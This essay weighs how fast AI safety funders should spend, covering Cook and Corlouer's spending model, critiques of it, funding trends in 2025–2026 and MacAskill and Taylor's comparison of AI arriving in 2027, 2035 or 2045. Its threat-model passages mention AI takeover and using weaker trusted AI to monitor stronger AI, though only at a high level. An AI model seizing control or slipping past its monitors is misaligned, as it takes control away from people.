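An annual rate of 2% is high if it covers only catastrophes. Forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus implied about an 18% chance of a global catastrophe this century, or roughly 0.25% a year. Any part of that due to AI must be subtracted, because the model counts AI risk separately. Most of the 2% must therefore cover unknown dangers and the chance that others solve the problem first. But if others solve the problem, the funder still has the money and can spend it on something else, such as malaria, so treating that outcome like a catastrophe makes saving look worse than it is.

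### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer imagined a single funder who controlled all the money set aside for AI risk, which they put at $4 billion in 2022. The funder wants artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board) to turn out well. Each year the funder buys some research and some influence and invests the rest. Research includes technical knowledge and trained researchers. Influence is control over how other people develop AI, whether through personal contacts or through laws. With their best guesses filled in, the three stocks change each year as follows:

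change in money = *r* × money − research spending − influence spending

change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × research

change in influence = (influence spending)^0.2 × influence^0.3 × *c* − 0.25 × influence

The growth rate *r* starts at 20%, about the pace at which the effective altruism community's money had grown since 2015, and falls towards 8.5%. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 produce steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget yields only 23% more research that year, so a funder who saved everything for the last moment would waste most of it. Spending $100 million a year for ten years buys five times as much research as spending $1 billion in one year.

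Influence also decays, with a half-life of 2.8 years, because the companies a funder knows well may fall behind others. Research decays more slowly, by 3% a year. The factor *c* stands for competition. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy 2% as much.

Research and influence together determine preparedness, *S*. If AGI arrives when preparedness is *S*, the chance of success is

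*Q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. *S*₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. A small increase in preparedness raises *Q* in proportion to *l* × *Q* × (1 − *Q*), which is greatest when *Q* is 50%. The same small increase raises *Q* 2.8 times as much for a funder at 50% as for one at 10%, and 250 times as much as for one at 0.1%.

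The funder chooses the spending schedule that makes the following total as large as possible:

*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) *p*(*t*) e^(−*dt*) d*t*

This calculation multiplies the chance of success at each future moment by the probability density of arrival, *p*(*t*), and by the discount, then adds up the results. It is the expected-value rule with a separate scenario for each date. The probability of late arrival, which is part of *p*(*t*), affects today's spending only to the extent that money saved for those later years could raise *Q* then.

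### From 35% a year to 5%

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three timelines, with medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and for three levels of difficulty. "Easy" meant a 25% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, "medium" 10% and "hard" 4%. The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the fund, followed by the gain over spending a constant 4% a year.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
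|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (gain 37.6%) | 18% (18.4%) | 15% (11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (39.3%) | 12% (14.9%) | 10% (12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (12.3%) | 8% (5.85%) | 5% (1.55%) |

The gains are relative, so if spending a constant 4% gave a 30% chance of success, a gain of 39.3% would raise it to about 42%. Every rate in the table is higher than the rate at which funders were spending, which Cook and Corlouer put at no more than 3%.

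In the table, a harder problem favors slower spending when the median is late and faster spending when it is 2030. With a late median, a funder facing a hard problem is on the flat bottom of the S-curve and does best to save until the fund is large enough to reach the steep part. With a 2030 median there is no time to save, so the same funder should spend at the fastest rate in the table.

The paper's figures are inconsistent. For the hard case with a 2050 median, Cook and Corlouer give the rate as about 5%, 6.5% and 9% in different places, and for the hard case with a 2040 median, they give it as 8% and 6%. They put the gain in the medium case for 2040 at around 30%, twice the figure in their table. In their summary they mention gains of 15% to 50%, but six of the nine gains in the table are below 15%. The general pattern holds despite these discrepancies, but the exact numbers are too unreliable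 to base a budget on.

Uncertainty about the inputs matters more. In an appendix added in November 2022, Cook drew nearly all of them at random from plausible ranges instead of fixing them. With these inputs, the best constant spending rate was only 4–6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until then and 6% afterwards. Cook used few samples and warned that the results were preliminary. They still favour spending more than funders did in 2022, but they don't support spending a third of the fund every year if the funder is unsure of most of the inputs.

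Michael Dickens's simpler model also gives low spending rates. In it, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. The date of AGI and the amount of research needed are uncertain, with long upper tails. If the research is finished before AGI arrives, the funder can enjoy whatever money remains; otherwise, everyone dies. With a median AGI date around 2050, spending peaks at about 3% a year. With a median one decade away, the funder spends 5% a year for that decade and 1–2% afterwards if AGI still hasn't come. With a median a century away, the funder spends nothing for fifty years.

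Much of the gap between 5% and 35% probably comes from how the models value leftover money. In Cook and Corlouer's model, leftover money has no value, so the only reason to save is to spend on safety later. An earlier version of Dickens's model made the same assumption and produced much higher spending rates, in some cases the entire fund. A foundation that also cares about malaria or animal welfare should therefore spend more slowly on AI than the table implies.

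Cook and Corlouer also built a second model, in which the funder holds a stock of skills, people and trust and can "crunch", converting it into direct work that soon goes out of date. With a median arrival date of 2030, the best rate of crunching was 5–10% a year, and with later medians it was at most about 3%. The heaviest crunching came after the single most likely year of arrival, because the model assumes that the stock grows by 20–40% a year, faster than the probability of arrival declines after its peak. Their timelines curve gives very little probability to arrival in the next few years, which would be hard to defend in late 2026.

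### Betting against one's own forecast

In most versions of the model, a funder who expects AGI soon should spend faster than one who expects it late. Cook and Corlouer describe two exceptions, which they call wagers.

In the first case, a funder expects AGI around 2030 and saves for later anyway. This makes sense when success is very unlikely in the near term but a few decades of saving would bring the fund to the steep part of the curve. The discount rate must also be low, and influence must either stay affordable or not matter much. The example assumes a 0.1% chance of success if AGI arrived immediately, a discount rate of 0.5%, and research that can largely replace influence.

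A small chance of late arrival can be enough to justify saving, as some invented figures show. Suppose that spending now would raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% if AI comes early, while investing the money would raise it from 5% to 40% if AI comes late. The gains are 0.2 and 35 percentage points, so saving is better whenever the probability of late arrival is above 0.2/35.2, or about 0.6%. Even a funder who is 95% sure of early arrival should save. But this holds only if the chance of success with early arrival is close to zero. If that chance is already 10%, as in the medium case, money spent now has far more effect and the wager usually fails. It also fails if no feasible amount of saving would reach the steep part of the curve, and steady spending is then best.

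In the second wager, the reverse of the first, a funder expects advanced AI to arrive around 2050 but spends heavily now. A very high discount rate would be enough to justify this. It can also make sense when research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either decays fast or is about to become expensive. In Cook and Corlouer's example, preparedness is roughly research^0.6 × influence^0.4, so if influence falls to a tenth of its level, the funder needs 4.6 times as much research to be equally prepared. By 2050 influence may cost so much that no realistic fund could buy enough of it, and any bought in 2022 would have decayed long before. The money can then do the most good in the less likely early scenarios, so the late scenarios stop affecting the decision even though they hold most of the probability.

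Cook and Corlouer wanted more research on the second wager because it can only be made for a limited time. Whether the wager applies depends on the price of influence, which they guessed from very little evidence. Cook spent "at least five minutes" on each input, and sometimes only five minutes.

### What a better forecast is worth

Cook later used the model to estimate how much a funder gains by learning more about timelines. Cook compared a forecast with a median of 2027 to the Metaculus forecast of the time, which had a median of 2039. A funder who starts out sure of the early forecast, becomes sure of the later one and changes the spending schedule to match gains about 40% in expected success. A funder who makes the opposite change gains about 20%. The exact figures were 35% and 20% in the main model and 45% and 18% in the model of crunching.

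Smaller changes of mind gained very little, and going from 40% to 60% confidence in the early forecast hardly altered the best schedule. An even mixture of the two forecasts has a median of 2030, only three years later than the early forecast alone. But the mixture gives a one in four chance that AI arrives after 2041, while the early forecast gives the same chance that it arrives after 2030. Most of the benefit therefore comes from accepting that AI could arrive much later than the median. A funder who is certain about 2027 has the most to gain from studying timelines, while one who already holds a broad distribution can leave further refinement to others.

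### Other funders, outside research and a movable date

Philip Trammell, an economist who studies the timing of philanthropy, thought the model was largely on the right track for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget. A funder who controls only part of it also has to consider how the others will respond. In the medium case for 2040, the best collective rate is 12%, or $480 million a year on $4 billion. If other funders hold $3 billion and already spend 16% of it, they cover the full $480 million. The funder with the last $1 billion should then save all of it rather than spend the 12% given in the table. But if the others foresee this, they may spend less now and leave more of the current spending to the last funder, so each funder's best rate depends on guesses about what the others will do.

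Cook replied that the approximation probably works well enough, because people working on AI risk share a goal and, Cook guessed, much of their work does little to change how AI companies behave. Cook conceded that it fits AI risk less well than it fits work to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, which has roughly one large funder. But funders can share a goal without knowing what the others will spend, and guessing becomes harder with each new large funder.

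Trammell also found errors that he thought were large enough to make the numerical results unreliable. One concerned the "fire alarm", an optional feature in which the funder learns that AGI is imminent and can spend part of the fund at the last minute. Cook and Corlouer wanted last-minute research to have worse returns, so they lowered its exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. Whether that lowers the output depends on the units. If a billion dollars is written as 1,000 million, the change lowers the output from 7.9 to 1.4, but if it is written as 0.001 trillion, the change raises the output from 0.13 to 0.71. Cook correctly answered that the main results assume no fire alarm, but had not yet worked through the other errors.

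Cook and Corlouer considered the model's biggest weakness, especially for people who expect AI to arrive late, to be that it includes only research the funder has paid for. By 2026 governments and companies were also funding some of this research. The Alignment Project, set up by the British government's AI Security Institute, has £27 million for alignment research from a coalition that includes Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. That is small compared with private philanthropy, but the longer AI takes to arrive, the more such money is likely to accumulate. Outside research therefore lowers the value of saving for late scenarios, for the same reason that early scenarios were neglected in Cotton-Barratt's first model.

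The arrival date is also fixed in the model, so influence can't delay it. Cook and Corlouer expected this to matter little for early arrivals, because funders could hardly postpone them. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, lets the date move in a model of an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If safety research takes computing power only from customers, and more of it early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. This fits Cook and Corlouer's guess, but Gan's model caps how long any capability can be delayed, so it can't show what a long delay would be worth. A funder who could delay arrival by several years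 would have a further reason to spend on influence, which neither model captures.

### The case for waiting

The strongest opposition to fast spending comes from patient philanthropy, the view that a funder with a low discount rate should invest most of its money and give it away much later. In this tradition, estimates of the best spending rate are just over 1% a year.

The prospect of AI weakens the case for investing now and giving later, but may not overturn it. A dollar that earns 8.5% a year becomes $5.11 after twenty years, or $3.43 after discounting at 2% a year. If there is an even chance that AI arrives first and makes the money useless, the expected value is $1.71, still more than the original dollar. Waiting is worse only if each dollar achieves at least 42% less by then than it does today, which could easily happen if many new donors arrive.

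In the summer of 2026, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson made a version of the argument for people who expect AI soon. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast episode about research in progress, they suggest that investors who take AI seriously could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their money. They favour spending most of it during the intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid progress after AI takes over AI research, rather than treating the arrival of AGI as a deadline. By then AI workers could replace human staff, so hiring would no longer limit what organisations can do.

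The argument depends heavily on the claim about hiring. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3, a research budget 100 times as large buys only four times as much research a year. If AI workers removed the diminishing returns, the same budget would buy 100 times as much. MacAskill worries that the argument may fail here, because learning to give money away well could require years of real-world experience that AI thinking can't shorten. The argument is also much weaker for small donors.

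Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that a draft by MacAskill had large donors giving about 5% of their current budget by the end of 2029. Carol N argues for 30–50%. These totals are roughly 1.5% and 9–15% a year, so Carol N's rate is close to Cook and Corlouer's rates for median timelines of 2040 and 2050.

The reply is that other donors' money will grow too, since most future donors who expect an AI boom already hold AI shares. Carol N imagines a donor whose $1 billion is half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until it has grown tenfold, while the money coming from other donors grows from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, the $10 billion is 1% of the total. Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* had made the same point on a smaller scale. A gift of $100,000 that would increase funding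 by 9% in one year would increase it by only 1% in the next. If returns fall in proportion to total funding, the early gift does nine times as much good.

Another objection to the waiting plan, from Mowshowitz, is that by the time the money is ready, people may be dead or may have lost control, and if things are going well, there will be plenty of funding without it. This is convincing for money meant to prevent an AI takeover, but less so for someone who thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Taylor discuss problems that would remain even if a takeover is avoided, and how donors might pay AI to work on them. Money for those problems can reasonably wait longer than money for alignment.

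The case for saving used to depend on AI arriving late, because savings needed decades to grow. It now depends on returns of 10 to 100 times from AI companies succeeding soon. If progress stalls and AI arrives in 2050, AI shares may well crash first, and a fund invested in them would shrink in the scenario that gives it the most time to spend. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent's instinct was that the chance is "not that low", and they cited an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Another suggested that funding would be worth much less in that world anyway. That may be true of emergency work, but slow-growing research fields would need steady money if AI arrives late. A funder who wants to save for a late arrival should therefore hold something other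 than AI shares.

### What funders did in 2025 and 2026

Cook and Corlouer's model, published in October 2022, assumes that wealth grows smoothly. They counted $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism community, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November, about three weeks after they published. In the model, halving the starting money lowers expected success by 31%. Nearly four years later, Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, described the movement as still recovering.

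Expected funding then rose sharply. Anthropic has now listed its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their stakes, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company has also pledged 5% of its shares. Before the listing, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) estimated the giving that depended on two such listings at $40 billion a year. Only part of this will go to AI safety, and nobody knows how fast it will come.

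The largest funder of AI safety, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), has already sped up its spending. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. As recently as March 2026, in its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it had warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year.

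Other funders are giving more too. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and about three times that in the first half of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to the field in 2025 and may give around $250 million in 2026. Coefficient Giving probably still provides more than half of the total, so the single-funder model is usable for now.

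Spending $1 billion a year would use 25% of the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer started with, the rate they recommended for an easy problem and a 2030 median. If that fund had grown by 20% a year with nothing spent, it would now hold $8.3 billion, and $1 billion would be 12% of it, the rate they recommended for a medium problem and a 2040 median. Either way, funders have moved from well below the model's range to inside it. But with the model's exponent, increasing annual spending from $351 million to $1 billion would buy only 37% more research a year if all of it went to research.

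Coefficient Giving is trying to improve those returns by creating new places to spend. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, an established laboratory. It also approved $10 million for an institute for mathematicians twelve days after the first conversation. Its main constraint is now staff time. An older grant shows why it values early spending. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The first group had five fellows, and MATS now trains several groups of around 100 a year. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

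Coefficient Giving cites two reasons for spending faster. One is shorter AI timelines. The other is that new donors are coming and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use the money well. It thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if AI came late. One team plans for AI arriving within a few years, while the rest hedge across different dates.

We can check the second reason against giving that has little to do with AI. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announces much faster spending on global health, including $2 billion for malaria. Reid gives the same explanation, which is that more donors are on the way, a dollar saves more lives before they arrive, and charities take time to grow. This argument doesn't depend on an AI timeline. If it also holds for AI safety, funders should spend faster than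 they did in 2022 whether AI comes in 2030 or 2050, and the chance that AI comes late affects what they buy more than how fast they spend.

That conclusion depends on the new money arriving. After FTX collapsed, some people who had left their jobs to start safety organisations found that the funding they expected was gone. Redwood's grant lasts two years, and a $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI lasts three. If AI progress slows and the shares fall before those grants run out, the organisations that expanded fastest will all be looking for money at the same time, while they still need to prepare for advanced AI that arrives late.

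## Arrival in 2027, 2035 or 2045: where does effort do most good?

Cook and Corlouer's model treats every success as equally good, except that it discounts later ones. But a world that avoids an AI takeover in 2027 might go on to a much better or worse future than one that avoids it in 2045. MacAskill and Taylor account for this difference in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough Forethought research note from January 2026. They leave aside how likely each date is and ask how much good a given effort would do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

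### Three arrival dates

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably develops advanced AI first. Progress after that comes mostly from better software, and is so fast that one company or government could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to overpower everyone else. Few governments, and few industries outside software, have adopted AI widely, and no binding international agreement covers it. People working on AI safety are rich from their shares in AI companies but have too little time to spend most of the money well.

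If arrival comes in 2035, the leading AI developer will probably still be American, but it may be a new company or a government project, and there is a substantial chance that it will be Chinese. Progress may have slowed, or stalled for a while when existing methods reached their limits. Society will have had almost a decade to get used to AI at roughly the current level, and some of the effects, from propaganda to faster science, will already have appeared.

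By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower than in the other scenarios, so people may be able to use large numbers of human-level AI workers before superintelligence arrives. The AI safety community has had nearly twenty more years to save money and work out a strategy. It may still lack good ways to spend the money if the field has become crowded or the important work has moved to China.

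MacAskill and Taylor point out that some projects are worth much more if advanced AI arrives at one date than at another. Outreach to school pupils helps only once they have careers, and a candidate for state office needs years to reach a more influential post, so both are worth more if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045. The same is true of building an AI safety community in China. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are worth most if AI arrives in 2027.

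### Two ways to improve the future

Let *P* be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and *V* the value of the future if humanity avoids one. *V* is measured on a scale where 0 is the future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. The expected value of the future is then *P* × *V*, and there are two ways to raise it:

takeover impact = (increase in *P*) × *V*

trajectory impact = (increase in *V*) × *P*

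Alignment work mostly raises *P*. Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, or helping societies reason better, mostly raises *V*. Many projects do both, but MacAskill and Taylor assume for simplicity that each does only one.

Suppose, for illustration, that *P* is 80% and *V* is 0.27. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027. Raising *V* by 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, about three times as much, though it might also be much harder.

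According to the two formulas, preventing a takeover does more good at a date when the future would otherwise go well, and improving the future does more good at a date when humanity is likely to keep control of it. Arguments about leverage usually omit these factors and compare only how far people could reduce the risk at each date.

### How the date changes each term

The 2027 scenario is more neglected and more dangerous, which favours working on it. If AI comes early, each person makes up a larger share of the total effort, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model, and there is more risk to remove. But later scenarios give resources more time to grow. At its past growth rate of 10–25% a year, the effective altruism community would have 2 to 6 times as much money and staff in 2035 as in 2027, and 6 to 56 times as much in 2045. It might also be able to hire AI workers. However, governments and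 other donors will have had the same extra years and may deal with the risk adequately on their own.

Many of the other arguments depend on the claim that progress after automation will be slower if automation comes later. MacAskill and Taylor give two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip production. AI will probably automate the faster routes earlier, so a late burst of progress is more likely to depend on the slower work of building factories. Second, if each gain in intelligence is harder to achieve than people expect, AI will arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards. Slower progress would give institutions more warning and let people use weaker, trusted AI to monitor stronger AI, which works badly when each system is far more capable than the last. *P* and *V* would therefore both tend to be higher at later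 dates.

Kokotajlo argued the opposite in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, a forum discussion held after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. If AI comes late, the missing piece is more likely to have been a new idea, and the world will by then have plenty of spare computing power to run it. Progress could be sudden, with few warning shots (limited AI disasters that alert people to the danger). Which argument holds depends on why AI is late. AI will probably improve slowly after automation if every step is hard, but it could improve very fast if research stalled until somebody found a new method. MacAskill and Taylor's 2035 scenario allows for such a stall, so they may be too confident that late AI would improve slowly.

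Later arrival also allows 8 to 18 more years of science, philosophy and experience with ordinary AI tools. Those tools could improve government decisions and defences against disease, but they could also spread misinformation and help people make weapons. MacAskill and Taylor weakly expect the benefits to be larger. But a longer wait also gives more time for a war between great powers or an engineered pandemic to occur before superintelligence can help prevent it. China would probably have more influence over the outcome too, partly because its chip industry would have time to catch up. MacAskill and Taylor both think extreme concentration of power is much more likely if China leads.

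Current methods may also be unusually safe. Today's AI systems first learn from human writing and so gain a detailed understanding of human values, which makes it easier to train them to act on those values. A system that learned from scratch to win strategy games would lack that understanding. AI that arrives early is especially likely to be built with current methods, which lowers the risk for 2027. MacAskill and Taylor consider this the most convincing argument that early arrival is safer, but still think the total risk of takeover is probably lower at later dates.

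Influence over AI developers is probably greatest if AI comes soon, because many people concerned about safety now work at or with the leading companies. Kokotajlo made the same point about personal contacts, which took far fewer steps to reach important people in America than in China. Another participant answered that one person's influence need not rise and fall with the country's total influence, just as most people's incomes barely follow GDP. Ord adds that people who warn about AI may lose credibility if years pass without the changes they predicted.

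It is hard to predict which company will lead, even a few years ahead. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo guessed that if transformative AI came within seven years, there was a 40% chance that OpenAI would build it, 20% for DeepMind and 40% for anyone else. Anthropic, now one of the leaders, did not exist yet. Safety researchers kept their influence as Anthropic rose, because its founders came from OpenAI and shared many of the researchers' concerns. They would probably have less influence if development moved to a government project.

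### The value of the future, factor by factor

To estimate *V*, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible. After avoiding a takeover, humanity must pass four more tests to reach such a future. *V* is therefore the product of the chances of passing each test, given that humanity has passed the earlier ones.

Humanity must avoid extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control almost all of the world's resources. It must also avoid other catastrophes, mainly wars and engineered pandemics. Enough people with power must have values good enough that careful reflection would lead them to a near-best future. Finally, those people must reflect well, without locking in their values too early, and must be able to bargain with people who want something else. MacAskill and Taylor set a fifth factor, for everything else,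 to 1 at every date. The products in the last row are recalculated from their estimates.

| Chance of passing | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
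| Good reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product (*V*) | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The published note gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, but 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40 is about 0.157. A future without takeover is therefore worth 1.75 times as much in Taylor's 2035 scenario as in the 2045 one, rather than the published 1.93. MacAskill's ratio rises slightly, from 1.58 to 1.62. The future in 2035 is worth 1.31 times as much as in 2027 on Taylor's figures and 1.56 times as much on MacAskill's, very close to the published ratios. The 2035 scenario still ranks first on both sets of figures, but MacAskill's values for 2027 and 2045 differ by only 4%, which is far too little to rank one above the other.

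To explain the first row, Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage at 10%, 30% and 50% for arrival in 2027, 2035 and 2045, and assumes that half of those cases end in extreme concentration of power. For the United States, the chance of such an advantage is 85%, 55% and 35%, and the chance that the advantage then leads to a coup is 22%, 10% and 7%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each country and adding the results gives a total danger of 24%, 21% and 27%, close to what the table implies. The total changes little, but American coups make up about four fifths of it in 2027, and Chinese dominance makes up about nine tenths in 2045.

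MacAskill and Taylor think late futures are worse mainly because of authoritarian influence, and early ones mainly because of concentration of power. Yet the row for concentration of power accounts for only a small part of the gaps between dates. Taylor's gap between 2035 and 2045 comes mostly from the last row, which contributes a factor of 1.38 to the total of 1.75. MacAskill's comes mostly from the row on values, which contributes a factor of 1.42 to the total of 1.62. Concentrated power affects those rows too, since a smaller ruling group is less likely to include anyone with good values. But those rows are among the hardest to estimate. Taylor calls the numbers in three of the four rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure about the last row.

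The low values also reflect a demanding moral view. MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that only people with broadly utilitarian sympathies have good enough values. Someone who thinks all futures without tyranny or catastrophe are about equally good can drop the last two rows. For the three dates, the first two rows then give 0.74, 0.77 and 0.71 for Taylor and 0.79, 0.84 and 0.76 for MacAskill. The best date beats the others by at most 10%, and the choice between dates depends almost entirely on how much risk people can remove.

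Even someone who accepts all four rows could easily get a different order. If Taylor had put the chance of good reflection and bargaining in 2027 at 66% instead of 50%, 2027 would have ranked first. Before the exercise, MacAskill and Taylor thought the latest dates were likely to have the best futures, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They regard including *V* as their main contribution, ahead of any of the numbers.

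### Which date to aim at

On these estimates, someone who could lower takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should work on the 2027 scenario instead if they could lower the risk there by more than 1.3 to 1.6 points. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do this, and advise them to focus on early arrival. For these people, late scenarios matter only if they are much more likely than early ones, or if work on them could be unusually effective.

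The authors suggest that funders, by contrast, aim closer to 2035. If AI research becomes automated in 2027, skilled people will probably be in short supply, and nobody could find good uses for tens of billions of dollars in time. With more time, organisations can grow and funders can perhaps buy AI labour. Organisations that are to use large sums in 2035 may need money long before then, so aiming for that date isn't a reason to hold back now.

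The advice for early arrival is already going out of date. In summary, MacAskill and Taylor favour focusing on arrivals 2 to 10 years away for work against takeover, with direct work best at the near end of that range. The end of 2027 was almost two years away in January 2026 and is now about one year away, so a 2027 arrival falls outside their range even as more forecasters come to expect it. People already inside an AI company or a government can still achieve something in a year, but someone who needs six months to find a job would have little time left to do the work.

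In their note, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively suggest that people trying to raise *V* focus on 2045, because *P* is higher at later dates and it is unclear whether the achievable increase in *V* is higher or lower. The late tail matters a great deal here, but the argument depends on how much *P* rises, which they don't estimate. If *P*, the chance of avoiding takeover, is 50% in 2027 and 90% in 2045, the same improvement is worth 1.8 times as much at the later date. If an optimist puts the two chances at 95% and 98%, it is worth only 3% more, and a small loss of influence over AI projects would cancel that gain. The case for focusing on 2045 is therefore much stronger for people who think early arrival is very dangerous.

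### The case for focusing on early arrival

In the leading comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, advises most people to focus on early arrival. He cites the neglect and danger of that scenario, and adds that people think more concretely about a situation close to their own, which probably protects them from some biases.

Greenblatt's own forecast is less extreme than this advice might suggest. The comment puts the chance that AI research is fully automated within two and a half years at about 25%, and within five years at 50%. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, Greenblatt raised the chance for the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. In the August interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt told Dwarkesh Patel that full automation might come around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats humans at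 every job around 2033. On these forecasts, the 2027 scenario was far from the most likely, and the advice to focus on early arrival depended heavily on leverage and transfer.

If, as Greenblatt expects, early-focused work transfers better than late-focused work, it can be the better choice even when AI is more likely to arrive late. As an invented example, suppose early-focused work keeps 60% of its value if AI comes late, late-focused work keeps 20% if AI comes early, and the two are otherwise equally good. If *p* is the chance of late arrival, early-focused work is worth (1 − *p*) + 0.6*p* and late-focused work is worth 0.2(1 − *p*) + *p*. These are equal when *p* is two thirds, so early-focused work is better unless late arrival is more than twice as likely as early arrival. If the two transferred equally well, early-focused work would be better only if early arrival were more likely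 than late arrival.

One reader of Ord's essay doubted Greenblatt's further claim that work focused on AI arriving early seldom does much harm if AI comes late. According to this reader, Anthropic and others justify moving to the front of AI development by saying that powerful AI could come soon and that from there they can do their best to make it safe, but they then push the front forward. If AI would otherwise have come late, this uses up time that everyone else needed. The objection is serious for work that speeds up AI development, but it has little force against research on monitoring AI or plans for a crisis.

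MacAskill and Taylor also think experienced people working against takeover should focus on the early scenarios. The remaining disagreement with them is about how many people should work on raising *V*. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the counterargument that a large share of work should go to raising *V* and that this work has more leverage in late scenarios. Greenblatt currently accepts neither claim but is very uncertain about both. Greenblatt also thinks funders have put too little into retreats and other ways of building a community concerned with the long-term future. Such work is often better suited to later arrival dates, though a retreat can also change what somebody does within months.

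### When early arrival is almost surely fatal

Greenblatt thinks that most projects have more leverage in riskier scenarios, but notes that this depends on the level of risk. The argument reverses if an early arrival would leave humanity almost no chance, whatever anyone does. Effort spent on that scenario would be wasted, and people could improve only the late scenarios, even if those are unlikely.

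Kokotajlo applied this reasoning to warning shots in the earlier forum discussion. If the chance of success is 1% without warning shots and 10% with them, effort probably does more good in the scenarios with them. People in AI safety call this "playing to your outs", after the cards that could still save a losing hand. The phrase appears in the title of *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment who thinks humanity is very likely doomed.

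The S-shaped curve from Cook and Corlouer's spending model shows when each side is right. On that curve, a little extra preparedness raises the chance of avoiding takeover in proportion to *P* × (1 − *P*), and so helps most at 50%. Call the chance *a* if AI comes early and *b* if it comes late, and suppose that early arrival is more dangerous, so *a* is smaller than *b*. The difference between the two gains is proportional to

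*a*(1 − *a*) − *b*(1 − *b*) = (*b* − *a*)(*a* + *b* − 1)

Since *b* − *a* is positive, the sign depends only on whether *a* + *b* is above or below 1. The same extra preparedness helps more in the early scenario if the two chances of avoiding takeover add up to more than 100%, and more in the late scenario if they add up to less.

An hour of work probably adds more to preparedness when fewer other people are working on the problem, which shifts the balance toward the early scenario. The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that an hour adds four times as much in that scenario, which is within the two- to sixfold range by which resources grow between 2027 and 2035.

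| Chance of avoiding takeover if AI comes early | If it comes late | Early gain divided by late gain | The same, with neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 3.4 | 13 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 30% | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.011 | 0.044 |

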